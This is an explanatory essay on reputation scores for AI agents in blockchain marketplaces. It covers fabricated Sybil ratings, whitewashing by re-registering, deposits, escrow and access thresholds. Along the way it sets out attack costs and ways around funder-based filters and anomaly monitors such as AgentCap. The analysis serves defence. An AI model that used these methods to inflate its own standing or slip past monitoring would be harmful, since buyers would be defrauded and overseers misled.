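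Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the value of what the score controls. Xiong and colleagues estimate that value on Base from the x402 payments each agent's wallet received. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74.

That ratio is based on agents' total income, not on what an attacker gains by inflating a score, and Xiong and colleagues leave open whether manipulated scores cause any losses. They also had to leave out payments that went through escrow or to shared wallets, so some agents earned more than the estimate shows. Still, manipulation can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. A fake translator that spends five cents on ratings and keeps the importer's $60 makes a profit if one such campaign in 1,100 finds a victim.

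### Who is behind the ratings

Even a cheap attack might not be used. To see whether this one is, Xiong and colleagues trace where reviewers got their first money. A new wallet usually can't do anything until someone sends it a little of the network's currency for fees, and that transfer is public. They identify each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on back to a root. Reviewers with the same root form a candidate group, even if they are active on different networks.

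Flagging reviewers because the same wallet funded them could implicate innocent people. Strangers who use a large exchange often receive their first currency from the same few exchange wallets. A marketplace might also fund wallets for all its users, or an employer for all its agents. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. In the abstract, they attribute "coordinated Sybil behavior" to the flagged reviewers. "Candidates", the term they use for the groups in the method section, fits the evidence better.

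The number of ratings per reviewer helps separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote roughly 630 ratings each, which ordinary customers are very unlikely to do. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote fewer than three each, while other reviewers wrote about eleven. Disposable wallets would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary people who happened to use the same exchange.

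The individual groups are more convincing than the totals. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The main test would have missed this group because it ignores contract funders. The researchers found it by tracing the contract's funding back to the operator.

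The purpose of these campaigns is less clear. Removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Among agents that still have ratings, the median score rises by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changes on Base. A principal trying to make agents look good would be unlikely to give them 70. Some of this may be automated activity meant to make a registry or platform look busy.

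On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look more like paid praise. Removing them lowers the median score by 11 points among agents that have other ratings, and by 15.9 points among those that declare a service. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers favour the agents most likely to find clients. But agents that declare a service are also the most likely to have real, satisfied clients. If those clients got their currency from the same exchange, the test would flag their honest ratings too, and removing them would lower the scores in the same way.

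### Counts since May

Later data are patchier. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers Ethereum until 9 June 2026 and finds that 95% of agents there had no client feedback and only 35 had more than four clients. If an agent has no feedback, the first rating anyone posts becomes its whole score. Registration has continued anyway, and according to Zhang and colleagues, blockchain-based agent markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October.

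The largest count of ratings since May comes from TrustAgent, a company that sells trust scores and so benefits if people distrust the raw data. Its *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) reports 374,082 ratings on Base by 28 July, about three times the May figure. One agent had received 280,882 of them (75%) from only 62 addresses. At the May price, those ratings would have cost about $760. Of all reviewers, 89.6% had rated exactly one agent.

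The total is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. In May, no agent had more than 1,552 ratings, so the other agents on Base must have had at least 121,000 between them. TrustAgent's July count gives them only 93,200, although the registry never deletes a record. The number of rated agents also falls, from 28,592 to 27,615. Either at least one count is incomplete or the two use different definitions. TrustAgent also misquotes the earlier study's figure for Ethereum agents left without ratings.

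The second, more important discrepancy is between the earlier 92.6% and the 8.8% that TrustAgent flagged when it ran its own Sybil filter on the 498 records of 150 randomly chosen agents. The company explains that the higher figure mostly reflects a few heavily rated agents, whereas its own sample represents typical ones. But Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent and found that 86.8% of rated agents on Base had only flagged ratings, which weighting can't explain. The two filters probably define suspicious groups differently, even though both rely on first funders. The share of manipulated ratings on Base will remain uncertain until someone runs both filters on the same data.

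### The reply from the standard's authors

*ERC-8004* warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and De Rossi and his co-authors never presented the raw average as a score to rely on. They describe the protocol's contribution as making signals public in a common format, and they expect other services to rate reviewers and filter the signals by reviewer. The first draft already kept complex scoring off the blockchain so that more sophisticated methods could develop outside it. The news site CryptoSlate compares the result to a shared rail for events, from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each compute their own scores. According to the blog of RNWY, a vendor in this market, co-author Davide Crapis also proposed independent monitoring services on a February 2026 podcast.

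This answers part of the criticism well. The summary function requires a list of reviewers, so a relying party that follows the standard would never average ratings from strangers. Even TrustAgent agrees that judgments about whom to believe don't belong in the storage layer.

But a filter only removes records, so it cannot supply a proof of payment that nobody attached, and Xiong and colleagues found no working layer of reviewer reputations for a relying party to filter with. The format also causes some of the trouble. An earlier version of the text limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have prevented the rating of −155,000. The current version has no such limit, so that the same field can hold revenue, response times and investment returns.

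Xiong and colleagues shared their main findings with the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. Their recommendations mostly concern defaults, such as having discovery tools hide agents without a working registration file and having the registry offer a safe way of averaging alongside the raw data. These recommendations seem reasonable, since a small buyer is unlikely to build its own Sybil filter.

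### What each defence adds to the price

Suppose 20 honest clients have each given an agent a score of 80, and its principal wants to raise the overall score to 90. The table compares the cost of doing so under different scoring rules. The costs are based on the median fee on Base for each rating and a fee of $0.017 for each payment, which is the average settlement fee that Ramji and colleagues calculate across networks that handle x402.

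| Scoring rule | What the principal needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, any value allowed | One rating of 290 | $0.003 |
| Average with values limited to 0–100 | 20 ratings of 100 | $0.05 |
| Median | 20 ratings of 100 | $0.05 |
| Average, one rating per wallet | 20 ratings from 20 wallets | $0.05, plus fees to fund the wallets |
| The same, with proof of payment | 20 payments to itself as well | $0.39, plus fees to fund the wallets |
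| Average, one vote per funder | 20 wallets with unrelated funders | Depends on finding the funders |

*Typed scales* would block the rating of 290. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction, with the contract rejecting values outside the range. This would also make honest ratings comparable, which is useful even without attackers. It would not stop false ratings within the range, and somebody would have to maintain the list.

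*Medians* resist manipulation until about half of the ratings are fake, but in this example faking that many is no harder than moving the average. A median protects much better against false blame. Three zeros were enough to pull an average from 90 to below 80, but it would take about 20 to lower a median that far. A median offers little protection to an agent with only two ratings. It also hides rare disasters, since a translator that serves 90% of its clients perfectly and robs the other 10% has a median of 100.

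*Caps on ratings per rater* limit crude repetition. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap of one would reduce the 280,882 ratings in TrustAgent's count to 62. The principal can get around a cap by opening more wallets. A cap also discards real information, because a client with a thousand completed jobs counts for no more than a client with one.

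A discount for short records has the same weakness. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* halves the quality part of the score for an agent with one rating and gives it full weight only at 1,024 ratings. This is a sensible measure of maturity, but fake ratings also count towards the total, and 1,024 of them cost about $2.76 on Base.

*Proof of payment* should help more, and Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring it, or at least showing how many ratings have it. Nobody currently checks the payment field. On Base, 92.6% of the records with a claimed payment come from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without one. Many of these payments seem to be real, since 668 of them lead to a single marketplace's escrow contract. Principals may have been paying themselves, or the marketplace may have funded its users' wallets, causing the test to flag honest clients.

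Even a verified payment may be one that the principal made to itself, which costs only the transaction fee unless an outsider takes a share. If an escrow service kept 5%, a circular payment of $100 would cost $5, and larger payments would cost more. Xiong and colleagues want the price of influence to rise in this way, either by weighting ratings by settled payments or by taking a deposit that the reviewer forfeits after a successful dispute, though the deposit system needs someone to decide disputes.

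*Grouping by funder* addresses the problem most directly, because it is meant to count principals instead of wallets. TrustAgent gives each group of reviewers with a common first funder a single vote, and Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar cap. Exchanges are again the difficulty. If the filter treats an exchange as an ordinary funder, thousands of unrelated customers share one vote. If it exempts exchanges, a principal can withdraw currency from an exchange to 20 new wallets and get 20 votes. A filter could look for other signs, such as wallets that rate the same agents in the same order, but a principal who knows about these signs can vary them.

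### Making the attacker spend money elsewhere

Ramji and colleagues, in a research group at Circle, the company that issues USDC, score sellers from payments instead of ratings. Their design is related to the trust flows in AgentValve. It gives a seller credit with a buyer only if that seller has received payments from other customers of the sellers the buyer already uses.

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $4 at a text-recognition service. Another customer has spent $3 there and $10 at a new translator. In one version of the formula, this customer adds the smallest of the three amounts, $3, to the translator's score. A principal can create a fake customer that pays its own translator $1,000, but the score rises by no more than the fake customer spends at the text-recognition service, and that money goes to somebody else. Dividing the spending among a hundred fake customers does not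 raise the limit. Ramji and colleagues prove that the translator's score with a buyer can never exceed the total that its principal has spent at outside businesses.

A test of the score used the records of 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in total. Under the strongest version of the score, putting a fake seller at the top of every buyer's list would have cost $8,259, a fifth of what the buyers had spent. Under a score that simply counts shared customers, as many recommendation systems do, the attack would have cost $358. Both methods were about equally good at predicting the next new seller a buyer would pay, ranking it first roughly 23% of the time. The extra security therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy, although predicting a purchase is different from predicting good work.

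A single targeted buyer is less well protected. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could have reached the top of its list for $291, 2.3% of that amount. Appearing somewhere in the top 25 for all 813 buyers would have cost $554. The real cost may be lower, since the attacker receives real services for the money and might use or resell them. New buyers get no scores, and a new seller has none until a customer with the right connections pays it.

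The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. A principal could break this assumption by first running a cheap, honest service, such as dictionary look-ups, until the purchasing agent has paid for it. Fake customers could then spend money there, and the principal would get it all back except the fees. The score of the principal's new translator could rise to the full amount that the purchasing agent had spent on look-ups, or higher in the versions that add up or pool support from several customers.

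## When an agent profits by abandoning its reputation

A score can be accurate and still fail to keep an agent honest. Suppose all 900 of the translator's ratings are genuine and its 4.6 average is a fair summary of its work. While the agent is holding advance payments from forty clients, its principal decides that the money is worth more than the agent's reputation, empties the wallet, shuts the agent down and registers a new one. A filter for fake ratings would have found nothing to remove.

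### What free names cost honest newcomers

An agent gains from whitewashing only if others treat its new name as well as they would treat an honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed this with a model in which members of a large network meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. A member who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see an accurate history of every name. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

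When names are permanent, a simple rule is enough to deter cheating: cooperate with everyone except a member who broke the rule in the last round. A cheater gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round. If members can freely take new names, a cheater can escape the punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The members could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then one vandal or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

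A sturdier custom is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established members sometimes cheat them. Suppose 10% of members leave after each round, so a member who cheats and changes names has a 90% chance of playing the next one. As a newcomer, it loses 2 points if it meets an established member who collects dues. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the 1 extra point it could have collected as an established member. The average loss is 1.9 points. For this loss to outweigh the 1 point gained by cheating, established members have to collect dues in at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%, of rounds.

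An honest newcomer can therefore expect slightly less than zero points from its first round, instead of 1. It recovers about half of that loss by collecting dues from later newcomers. Under this custom, members lose on average about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation, or 11% if a fifth of them leave after each round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better than dues in a large network where members occasionally make mistakes. Established members must expect to do better than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and starting again. Dues create this gap efficiently because half of what the newcomer loses goes to the other member. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient by this measure, since it lowers their income without benefiting anyone. But reputation in this model only motivates members and doesn't measure their skill, whereas a two-page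 trial also shows the importer whether a translator is any good.

In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of *Magic* cards who expected the person without a reputation to post a card first. The lower prices that new sellers received in the later eBay experiment may also be dues of this kind.

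### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee makes the dues explicit, and members no longer need to mistreat newcomers who have paid it. If the network shares the fees among its existing members, the money isn't wasted. But members who leave early won't get their fee back, and others may stay only to collect the payments.

The larger problem is that a fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating can keep poor members out. Suppose again that 10% leave after each round, so a member can expect about 10 points over its lifetime. One unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor member and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. To deter the rich member from cheating for 1 point, the fee has to be at least 111 units. The poor member would then pay the equivalent of 111 points to gain about 10, so it stays out. AgentValve's charge of $60 for a newcomer's first $60 job has the same problem,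 since a dishonest seller with savings can afford it more easily than an honest seller without them.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to offer each person one special name per marketplace, which can't be replaced. Ordinary names remain available, but everyone treats their owners as cheats. Choosing the special name is in effect a promise not to start again. Cooperation returns to nearly its full level, newcomers pay no dues, and the system excludes nobody for being poor. However, somebody must check who has already had a special name.

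### Honest work or a single theft

Members in Friedman and Resnick's model play for the same stakes in every round, but in a market, a better reputation brings an agent more business, and with it more of other people's money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models stakes that grow with reputation.

In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its level, or average rating, and its maturity, with recent evidence counting most. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business clients give the agent. In the paper's numerical runs, business is the square root of level times maturity, so a perfect rating brings in 20% of the maximum business at a maturity of 0.04 and 80% at a maturity of 0.64.

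In each period, the principal chooses between honest work and a single theft. Honest work earns a fee, and the principal decides how much to spend on quality, which affects future ratings. Theft brings in a larger sum at once, but the agent restarts with less reputation. As the agent's reputation improves, the principal has more future fees to lose and more to steal. A higher score can therefore make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the future fees or the amount it can steal grows faster.

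The simplest version of the choice looks at one period only. It uses these quantities:

- *v* is the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in the period.
- *θ* is the share of *v* that a thief can take.
- *f* is the honest agent's fee, as a share of *v*.
- *k* is the deposit, as a share of *v*, which the agent forfeits after a theft.
- *a* is the cost of having each dollar of the deposit locked up for the period.
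- *R* is the cost of re-entry, including whatever it takes to attract clients again.

Theft brings in (*θ* − *k*)*v* − *R*. Honest work brings in *fv* − *akv*, minus any spending on quality. Leaving out that spending, which would only make theft more attractive, theft pays more now when

[*θ* − *f* − *k*(1 − *a*)]*v* > *R*

Suppose a thief can take half of the business, the fee is 5%, re-entry costs $10 and there is no deposit. If *v* is the value of the business, theft is more profitable than honest work when 0.45*v* exceeds $10, or when *v* is above about $22. With a deposit of 30% and a locking cost of 2% of the deposit, the extra gain from theft before re-entry falls to 0.156*v*, and the threshold rises to about $64. These inputs are illustrative.

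### What future income changes

The one-period comparison leaves out everything the agent could earn later. In the full model, a payment next period is worth *β* times the same payment today, with *β* between 0 and 1. *β* is close to 1 if clients arrive often and the principal is patient.

Gatta and colleagues derive an exact formula for the case where reputation changes so slowly that it is effectively fixed. An honest agent then earns the same amount in every period, and its future income is worth 1/(1 − *β*) times that amount. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming nobody hires the thief's new identity.

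| *β* | Theft pays above, with no deposit | Theft pays above, with a 30% deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22 | $64 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $89 |
| 0.8 | $40 | Never |
| 0.9 | Never | Never |

When *β* is 0.8, for example, honest work is worth five periods of fees, or 25% of *v*. A thief takes 50% of *v* but pays $10 to re-enter, so without a deposit, theft is more profitable than honest work when *v* is above $40. When *β* is 0.9, the fees are worth as much as the thief would take, so the $10 re-entry cost makes theft less profitable at any *v*.

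The threshold depends on how much business the new identity attracts. If it immediately attracts $20 of business per period, the threshold at *β* = 0.8 falls from $40 to $24. If it attracts more than about $22, the principal does best by stealing in every period. Fabricated ratings, which cost a few cents, could let a new identity attract that much business so quickly. The formula also holds reputation fixed after a theft, so a thief never rebuilds its reputation and an honest newcomer never improves its own. The thresholds could be quite different in a market where reputations can recover or grow.

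Gatta and colleagues relaxed this assumption by solving the full model numerically. In one set of runs, a thief could take 70% of the business, the honest fee was 6%, *β* was 0.9, and each period moved an agent's reputation a thousandth of the way towards its latest results. Without a deposit, temptation rose with reputation, and agents with enough business did best by stealing. By their formula, the boundary is about 45% of the maximum business. With a 30% deposit, temptation fell as reputation improved, and no agent gained by stealing.

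In the first result, honest fees were worth 60% of *v* over the agent's lifetime, slightly less than the 70% a thief could take. By the same formula, a deposit of 10% of *v* would have closed that gap. When reputation changed faster, by up to a fifth of the way per period, the boundary deviated from the formula, and a better rating no longer increased the temptation to steal in every case. Gatta and colleagues leave testing the model with data from agent markets to future work.

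They also compare a thief that starts again under a new name with one that keeps its old name and a damaged rating. Keeping the name generally makes theft profitable in more situations, because the agent retains its maturity. They count one theft as one very bad result, so if each result moves the rating by a thousandth, a perfect rating falls only to 0.999 and the thief has no reason to change names.

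Gatta and colleagues infer that a market should make thieves start again. In an open system nobody can force them to, and a principal will restart in whichever way is more profitable. A scorer can still make the old name nearly worthless by recording the theft as an enforcement event and capping the score. The risk that the principal will switch to a new name matters only once the old one carries a real penalty.

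### What a deposit costs honest agents

Staking and slashing reduce what an agent gains by stealing. In the one-period example, a deposit of 46% of the business would remove the gain from theft at any size. But honest agents must post the deposit too. If locking up funds costs 2% per period, a 30% deposit costs 0.6% of *v*, or 12% of the agent's fee.

An honest agent pays this cost in every period, whereas a thief forfeits the deposit once. If *a* is greater than 1 − *β*, keeping the deposit locked costs the honest agent more over its lifetime than the deposit is worth. A larger deposit then makes temptation rise faster, or fall more slowly, as the agent's business grows. In the fixed-reputation case, Gatta and colleagues find that this weakens the deposit's effect but doesn't make theft profitable in any additional situations.

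They suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses. Interest seems better, because an asset with few other uses may cost an agent little to lose as well as little to lock up. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes deposits of computing time, such as hours on specialised chips. These would be a burden for a busy agent, which needs the computing time to do its work.

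Deposits can also make honest work worse. Gatta and colleagues show that a higher deposit never increases the best level of effort for agents that never steal, and can reduce it. Better work brings in more business, but each extra dollar of business now requires a larger deposit, so improving quality is less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. A higher rating can also reduce effort, because there is less to gain from improving it further. Greater maturity has the opposite effect, because a good rating attracts more business when more evidence supports it.

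Escrow instead reduces the amount an agent can steal. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026, an evaluator decides whether to release the payment. If escrow cut the share a thief could take from 50% to 10%, the one-period threshold without a deposit would rise from $22 to $200. Neither deposits nor escrow cover what an agent can gain outside the job. A translator that sells a confidential contract to a competitor may earn many times its fee, so a deposit based on the fee would not deter it.

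### Who decides that an agent cheated

Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits because everyone pays a fee on entry, so nobody has to judge anyone's conduct. Deposits require a central authority to judge conduct, and many people online distrust such authorities.

Deterrence also depends on how likely the judge is to catch the thief. If that probability is *p*, a deposit deters a theft only if *p* times the deposit exceeds the gain. In AgentCity, the agents that repeat a valuable task vote on whether the original work was sound. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest checker notices manipulation between 33% and 67% of the time. The table shows what their formula implies for three checkers and a theft worth $60.

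| Checkers colluding with the thief | Chance of detection | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% to 96% | $86 to $62 |
| One | 55% to 89% | $109 to $67 |
| Two or three | 0% | No deposit is enough |

These chances may be too high. The formula treats one honest checker's alarm as enough, as long as most checkers are honest. If two of the three had to notice the manipulation for themselves, the lowest chance with no collusion would drop from 70% to 25%, and the deposit would have to be about $235. The chances in the table would also be lower if the checkers shared a language model.

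Checkers need an incentive to be careful, but rewarding agreement can discourage them from reporting what they see. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised AI services, a human auditor earns a reward for voting with the consensus and may lose a deposit for voting against it, with a greater risk for auditors with poor records. Suppose an honest auditor votes against the consensus 10% of the time, the reward is $1, the penalty is $20, and the chance of a penalty after such a vote rises steadily from 10% for a perfect record to 50% for the worst. An auditor with a score of 0.9 then earns about 62 cents per vote on average, while one with a score of zero loses about 10 cents. The same rule can penalise an auditor who alone spots a theft, so the safest vote is the one that others are likely to cast.

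A judge can also punish an honest agent. In the earlier example, losing a 30% deposit costs the translator six periods of fees. The table adds the judge's errors to the case where *β* is 0.8 and a 30% deposit made theft unprofitable at any size. It assumes that a wrongly punished agent keeps its reputation, and that a thief changes names even if the judge misses the theft.

| How the judge performs | Theft pays above |
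|---|---|
| Makes no errors | Never |
| Wrongly punishes an honest agent in 5% of periods | $182 |
| Misses 30% of thefts | $143 |
| Makes both kinds of error | $69 |

Even with both kinds of error, the deposit is better than none, since the threshold without one was $40. But wrongful penalties encourage theft by making honest work less profitable. They also drive honest agents away, an effect the table leaves out. Raising the deposit to make up for missed thefts makes each wrongful penalty larger. If the accuser or the judge gets the forfeited money, they have a reason to find misconduct where there was none.

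### Holding the principal responsible

Fees and deposits make a name more expensive to abandon, whereas tying the agent to its principal means it can no longer escape by taking a new name. If clients could pursue the principal and re-entry cost $1,000 instead of $10, the one-period threshold without a deposit would rise from $22 to about $2,222. Tying the agent to its principal also works when the agent has no memory of past sanctions. Johnson points out that under rules such as the EU AI Act, whoever deploys an AI system is responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is.

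Legal responsibility is of little use if nobody can find the principal, and few people would sue a stranger abroad over $60. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

Publishing every principal's real name would help clients find them, but it would considerably reduce the principals' privacy. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* observes that a real name now indexes a vast, permanent collection of information about a person. If the importer's name were attached to its purchasing agent on a public blockchain, competitors could see which suppliers it paid and when.

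An identity can last without being public. Moore (2018), writing about online debate, distinguishes between how hard an identity is to replace and how easily others can connect it to a person's activities elsewhere. Preventing whitewashing requires only that identities be hard to replace. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people care about the esteem they earn under a pseudonym, even though they can soften a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms. This concern for esteem may restrain some principals, but it seems a weak protection against one who runs dozens of agents purely for income.

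Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person names keep the two properties apart through a technique called a blind signature:

1. The principal creates a new digital key, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an intermediary with proof of legal identity.
2. The intermediary checks that this principal has not already had a key for the marketplace, then signs the disguised key without seeing what it is.
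3. The principal removes the disguise, which leaves a signed key that anyone can verify.

The intermediary knows that the principal has a key but not which one. It could still guess which if only one new agent appeared soon after it signed a key, so principals should wait a random length of time before using theirs. The scheme prevents a thief from returning with a clean name, but it does not reveal the thief's identity to a victim who wants to sue.

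If a marketplace uses one name per principal for every kind of work, a thief has nowhere to start again, but clients can connect all of the principal's activities. Separate names for translation and medical advice protect privacy better, but they allow a thief in one field to start again in the other. A principal may also have good reasons to run a hundred agents, and it can set up new companies. The scorer would have to link all of these agents and companies to the same principal without revealing who it is.

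Somebody also has to decide which identity documents are acceptable, and people without them cannot get a trusted name. Friedman and Resnick expect each marketplace to have a single intermediary, because competing ones would have to share their lists of applicants. They suggest auctioning the role and auditing the winner. An agent with a permanent name can't register again if it loses its key or is wrongly found at fault, so the intermediary would need a way to replace lost keys, and the marketplace would need a way to correct its findings.

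A compromise is to require identification only from agents whose business exceeds a threshold. In the one-period example without a deposit, an agent with less than $22 of business gains nothing by stealing, so it could remain anonymous. The principal would not benefit from dividing a larger business among several anonymous agents as long as replacing each one cost $10. But if replacing an agent cost only $1, the threshold would fall to about $2, and almost every translator would have to identify itself.

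## Using a score to decide who gets access

Deposits and verified identities make cheating less profitable, but the purchasing agent still needs a rule for using scores to decide which translator gets the contract. Some rules only sort a list, while others admit or refuse an agent on its score alone. A wrong score can do more harm when the rule depends on it more heavily.

### Rules that keep the door open

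The least restrictive rule is to sort agents by score and exclude nobody. If a score is wrong, the buyer may hire a worse agent than it could have and lose the difference in value between the two. That loss is small when every agent on the list is acceptable, so ranking suits cheap jobs and lists that other checks have already narrowed. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways for agents to establish trust and allows ranking by reputation even for high-stakes work, as long as the agents on the list have passed the other checks.

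Always hiring the highest-scoring agent is a much stricter rule than it seems, because only one agent passes. A dishonest principal only needs its fake agent to outscore the best rival to get all of the buyer's jobs. If the buyer instead picks at random from the top ten, a fake that reaches the top gets about a tenth of them.

A score can also determine how much of an agent's work to check. Suppose having another agent translate a text back costs $4 and catches 80% of bad translations. For a translator with a 95% success rate, the check is worth paying for when a bad translation would cost more than $100. For one with an 80% success rate, the threshold is $25. If the less reliable translator forges a score of 95%, the buyer wrongly skips the check on jobs where a mistake would cost between $25 and $100. This loses the buyer at most $12 a job on average, because the buyer still checks jobs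 where a mistake would cost more than $100.

The buyer should also check some jobs at random whatever the score, or it may never discover that the score is wrong. Discovery can still be slow, since a buyer that checks one job in ten will catch this translator about once in 62 jobs.

How much checking an agent needs also depends on how much harm it could do. *KYA* (2026) describes a risk score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's tools, the data it handles and how much supervision it has. An agent below 30 can run unattended in a restricted environment, and one at 85 or above needs explicit approval. In an example with agents that process loans, one that reviews risk decisions scores 77, and its autonomy contributes the most, 30 points. Another can only look up identity records, but it scores 42 because it comes from a third party and handles personal data. Organisations that use the system can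 lower the threshold for approval but not raise it. The risk score doesn't measure reputation, but it can complement a score that does, because a translator with a perfect record could still do a lot of damage if it had permission to move money.

An exposure limit uses the score to cap the loss an agent can cause the relying party in one dealing. Even if the score is wrong, the loss cannot exceed the limit. This is reasonable when the relying party can divide a job or withhold information, for example by sending a contract in sections with the names removed. All unfamiliar agents also have to share one limit, as Zhang and colleagues arrange in AgentValve, so that an attacker cannot multiply it by creating Sybil identities.

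If the limit rises with the score, a principal can build up a record on small jobs and then steal on the first big one, a tactic Hu and Rong call "reputation milking". The limit should therefore rise slowly and never exceed what the relying party can afford to lose.

### Rules that can shut an agent out

A threshold can work alongside other evidence. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a score from 0 to 100 measures a web service's confidence that a client is an AI agent. The service sets a required score for each operation and grants access only if the client reaches it and also satisfies the service's identification and authorisation rules. If the score is too low, the service can give the client a challenge instead of refusing access. Permissions expire and have usage limits. The same threshold rule would work for reputation scores.

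If a network requires a minimum score in addition to other checks, a forged score alone won't get an agent in. A wrongly low score can still keep out an honest agent, unless the network offers another way to qualify, such as a trial job or a larger deposit. The rule is reasonable when admitting a bad agent would do a lot of damage and at least one of the other checks is hard to forge.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) describes a design in which the score alone can decide whether an agent keeps its access. The score is a moving average of the agent's results, and if it falls below a threshold, a blockchain contract can blacklist the agent's key or take its deposit. With a weight (λ) of 0.9 on the previous average, an agent at 0.80 would fall below 0.70 after two results of zero. An honest agent with a wrongly low score could therefore lose its access, and perhaps its money, before anyone had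 looked at the case. If the score is wrongly high, the relying party could lose whatever the agent can take once it has access.

A threshold alone is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and when refused agents have another way to get access. It can be enough for a purchase of a few cents, because almost any further check would cost more than the purchase. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect short, predictable, low-risk tasks to bypass most of their framework, since the burden of the checks might exceed the value of the task.

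The case for using a threshold is stronger when it takes authority away, because delay can be harmful when an agent is misbehaving. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system in which each normal outcome moves an agent's score 1% of the remaining distance towards 1, while each anomaly cuts it by 30%. An agent that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.56 after one anomaly. A second anomaly takes it to 0.39, and it loses permission to write data. A third takes it to 0.27, and the system revokes all its permissions and isolates it.

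This method reacts quickly, but it can penalise an agent heavily for false alarms. Recovering from a single anomaly takes 79 normal outcomes. If the system wrongly labelled 5% of an honest agent's actions as anomalous, the agent's score would average about 0.39 in the long run, so it would spend much of its time without permission to write. In tests of 23 settings, the system isolated agents after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial stayed authorised. Because each trial included only one legitimate request, the tests provide little evidence of how the system would treat a busy honest agent over several months.

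At least the anomalies come from the system's own monitoring. If a drop in public ratings could trigger the same response, a competitor could shut an agent out for less than a cent. A sudden drop in a public score is a good reason to pause an agent's access and investigate, but not to take its deposit.

### What a threshold does to 1,000 applicants

Suppose 2% of applicants are malicious, and a score threshold admits 95% of honest agents and 40% of malicious ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, it admits 931 honest agents and 8 malicious ones, and rejects 49 honest agents and 12 malicious ones.

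Screening reduces the malicious share from 2% of applicants to 0.85% of admitted agents (8 of 939). But 49 of the 61 refused agents (80%) are honest, so a refusal does not prove bad intent.

The odds that an admitted agent is malicious equal the odds among applicants multiplied by the ratio of the malicious pass rate to the honest pass rate, which here is (2/98) × (0.40/0.95). The threshold therefore lowers the malicious share only if malicious agents pass less often than honest ones, and malicious agents can raise their pass rate by buying ratings. The table shows what happens when some of the 12 malicious agents that would have failed buy ratings.

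| | Malicious agents admitted | Honest agents refused | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 20 | 0 | 2.00% |
| Threshold, nobody buys a pass | 8 | 49 | 0.85% |
| Threshold, half of the 12 buy a pass | 14 | 49 | 1.48% |
| Threshold, all 12 buy a pass | 20 | 49 | 2.10% |

In the last case, the threshold is worse than none, because it lets in every malicious agent and still turns away 49 honest ones. This is plausible, since Xiong and colleagues found that one fabricated rating would take the median rated agent past a threshold of 90.

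Requiring other evidence along with the score makes the rule much harder to defeat. Suppose the relying party also requires a credential that 95% of honest agents and 30% of malicious ones can present, and passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the other. On average, about 884 honest agents and 2.4 malicious ones now get in, so 0.27% of the admitted agents are malicious. If every malicious agent buys a passing score, an average of 6 get in and the share rises to 0.67%, about a third of what it would be without any checks.

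This works only if the relying party requires both a good score and the credential. If it accepts either one, a principal who can buy a score doesn't need the credential, and all 20 malicious agents get in.

### What an exposure limit changes

A score threshold affects how many malicious agents get in, and an exposure limit affects how much each one can take. If every admitted agent gets one job and every malicious one takes all it can, the total loss is the number of malicious agents admitted multiplied by the exposure limit.

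| | Malicious agents admitted | Loss at $5,000 exposure | Loss at $50 exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 20 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Threshold that works | 8 | $40,000 | $400 |
| Threshold that every malicious agent passes | 20 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

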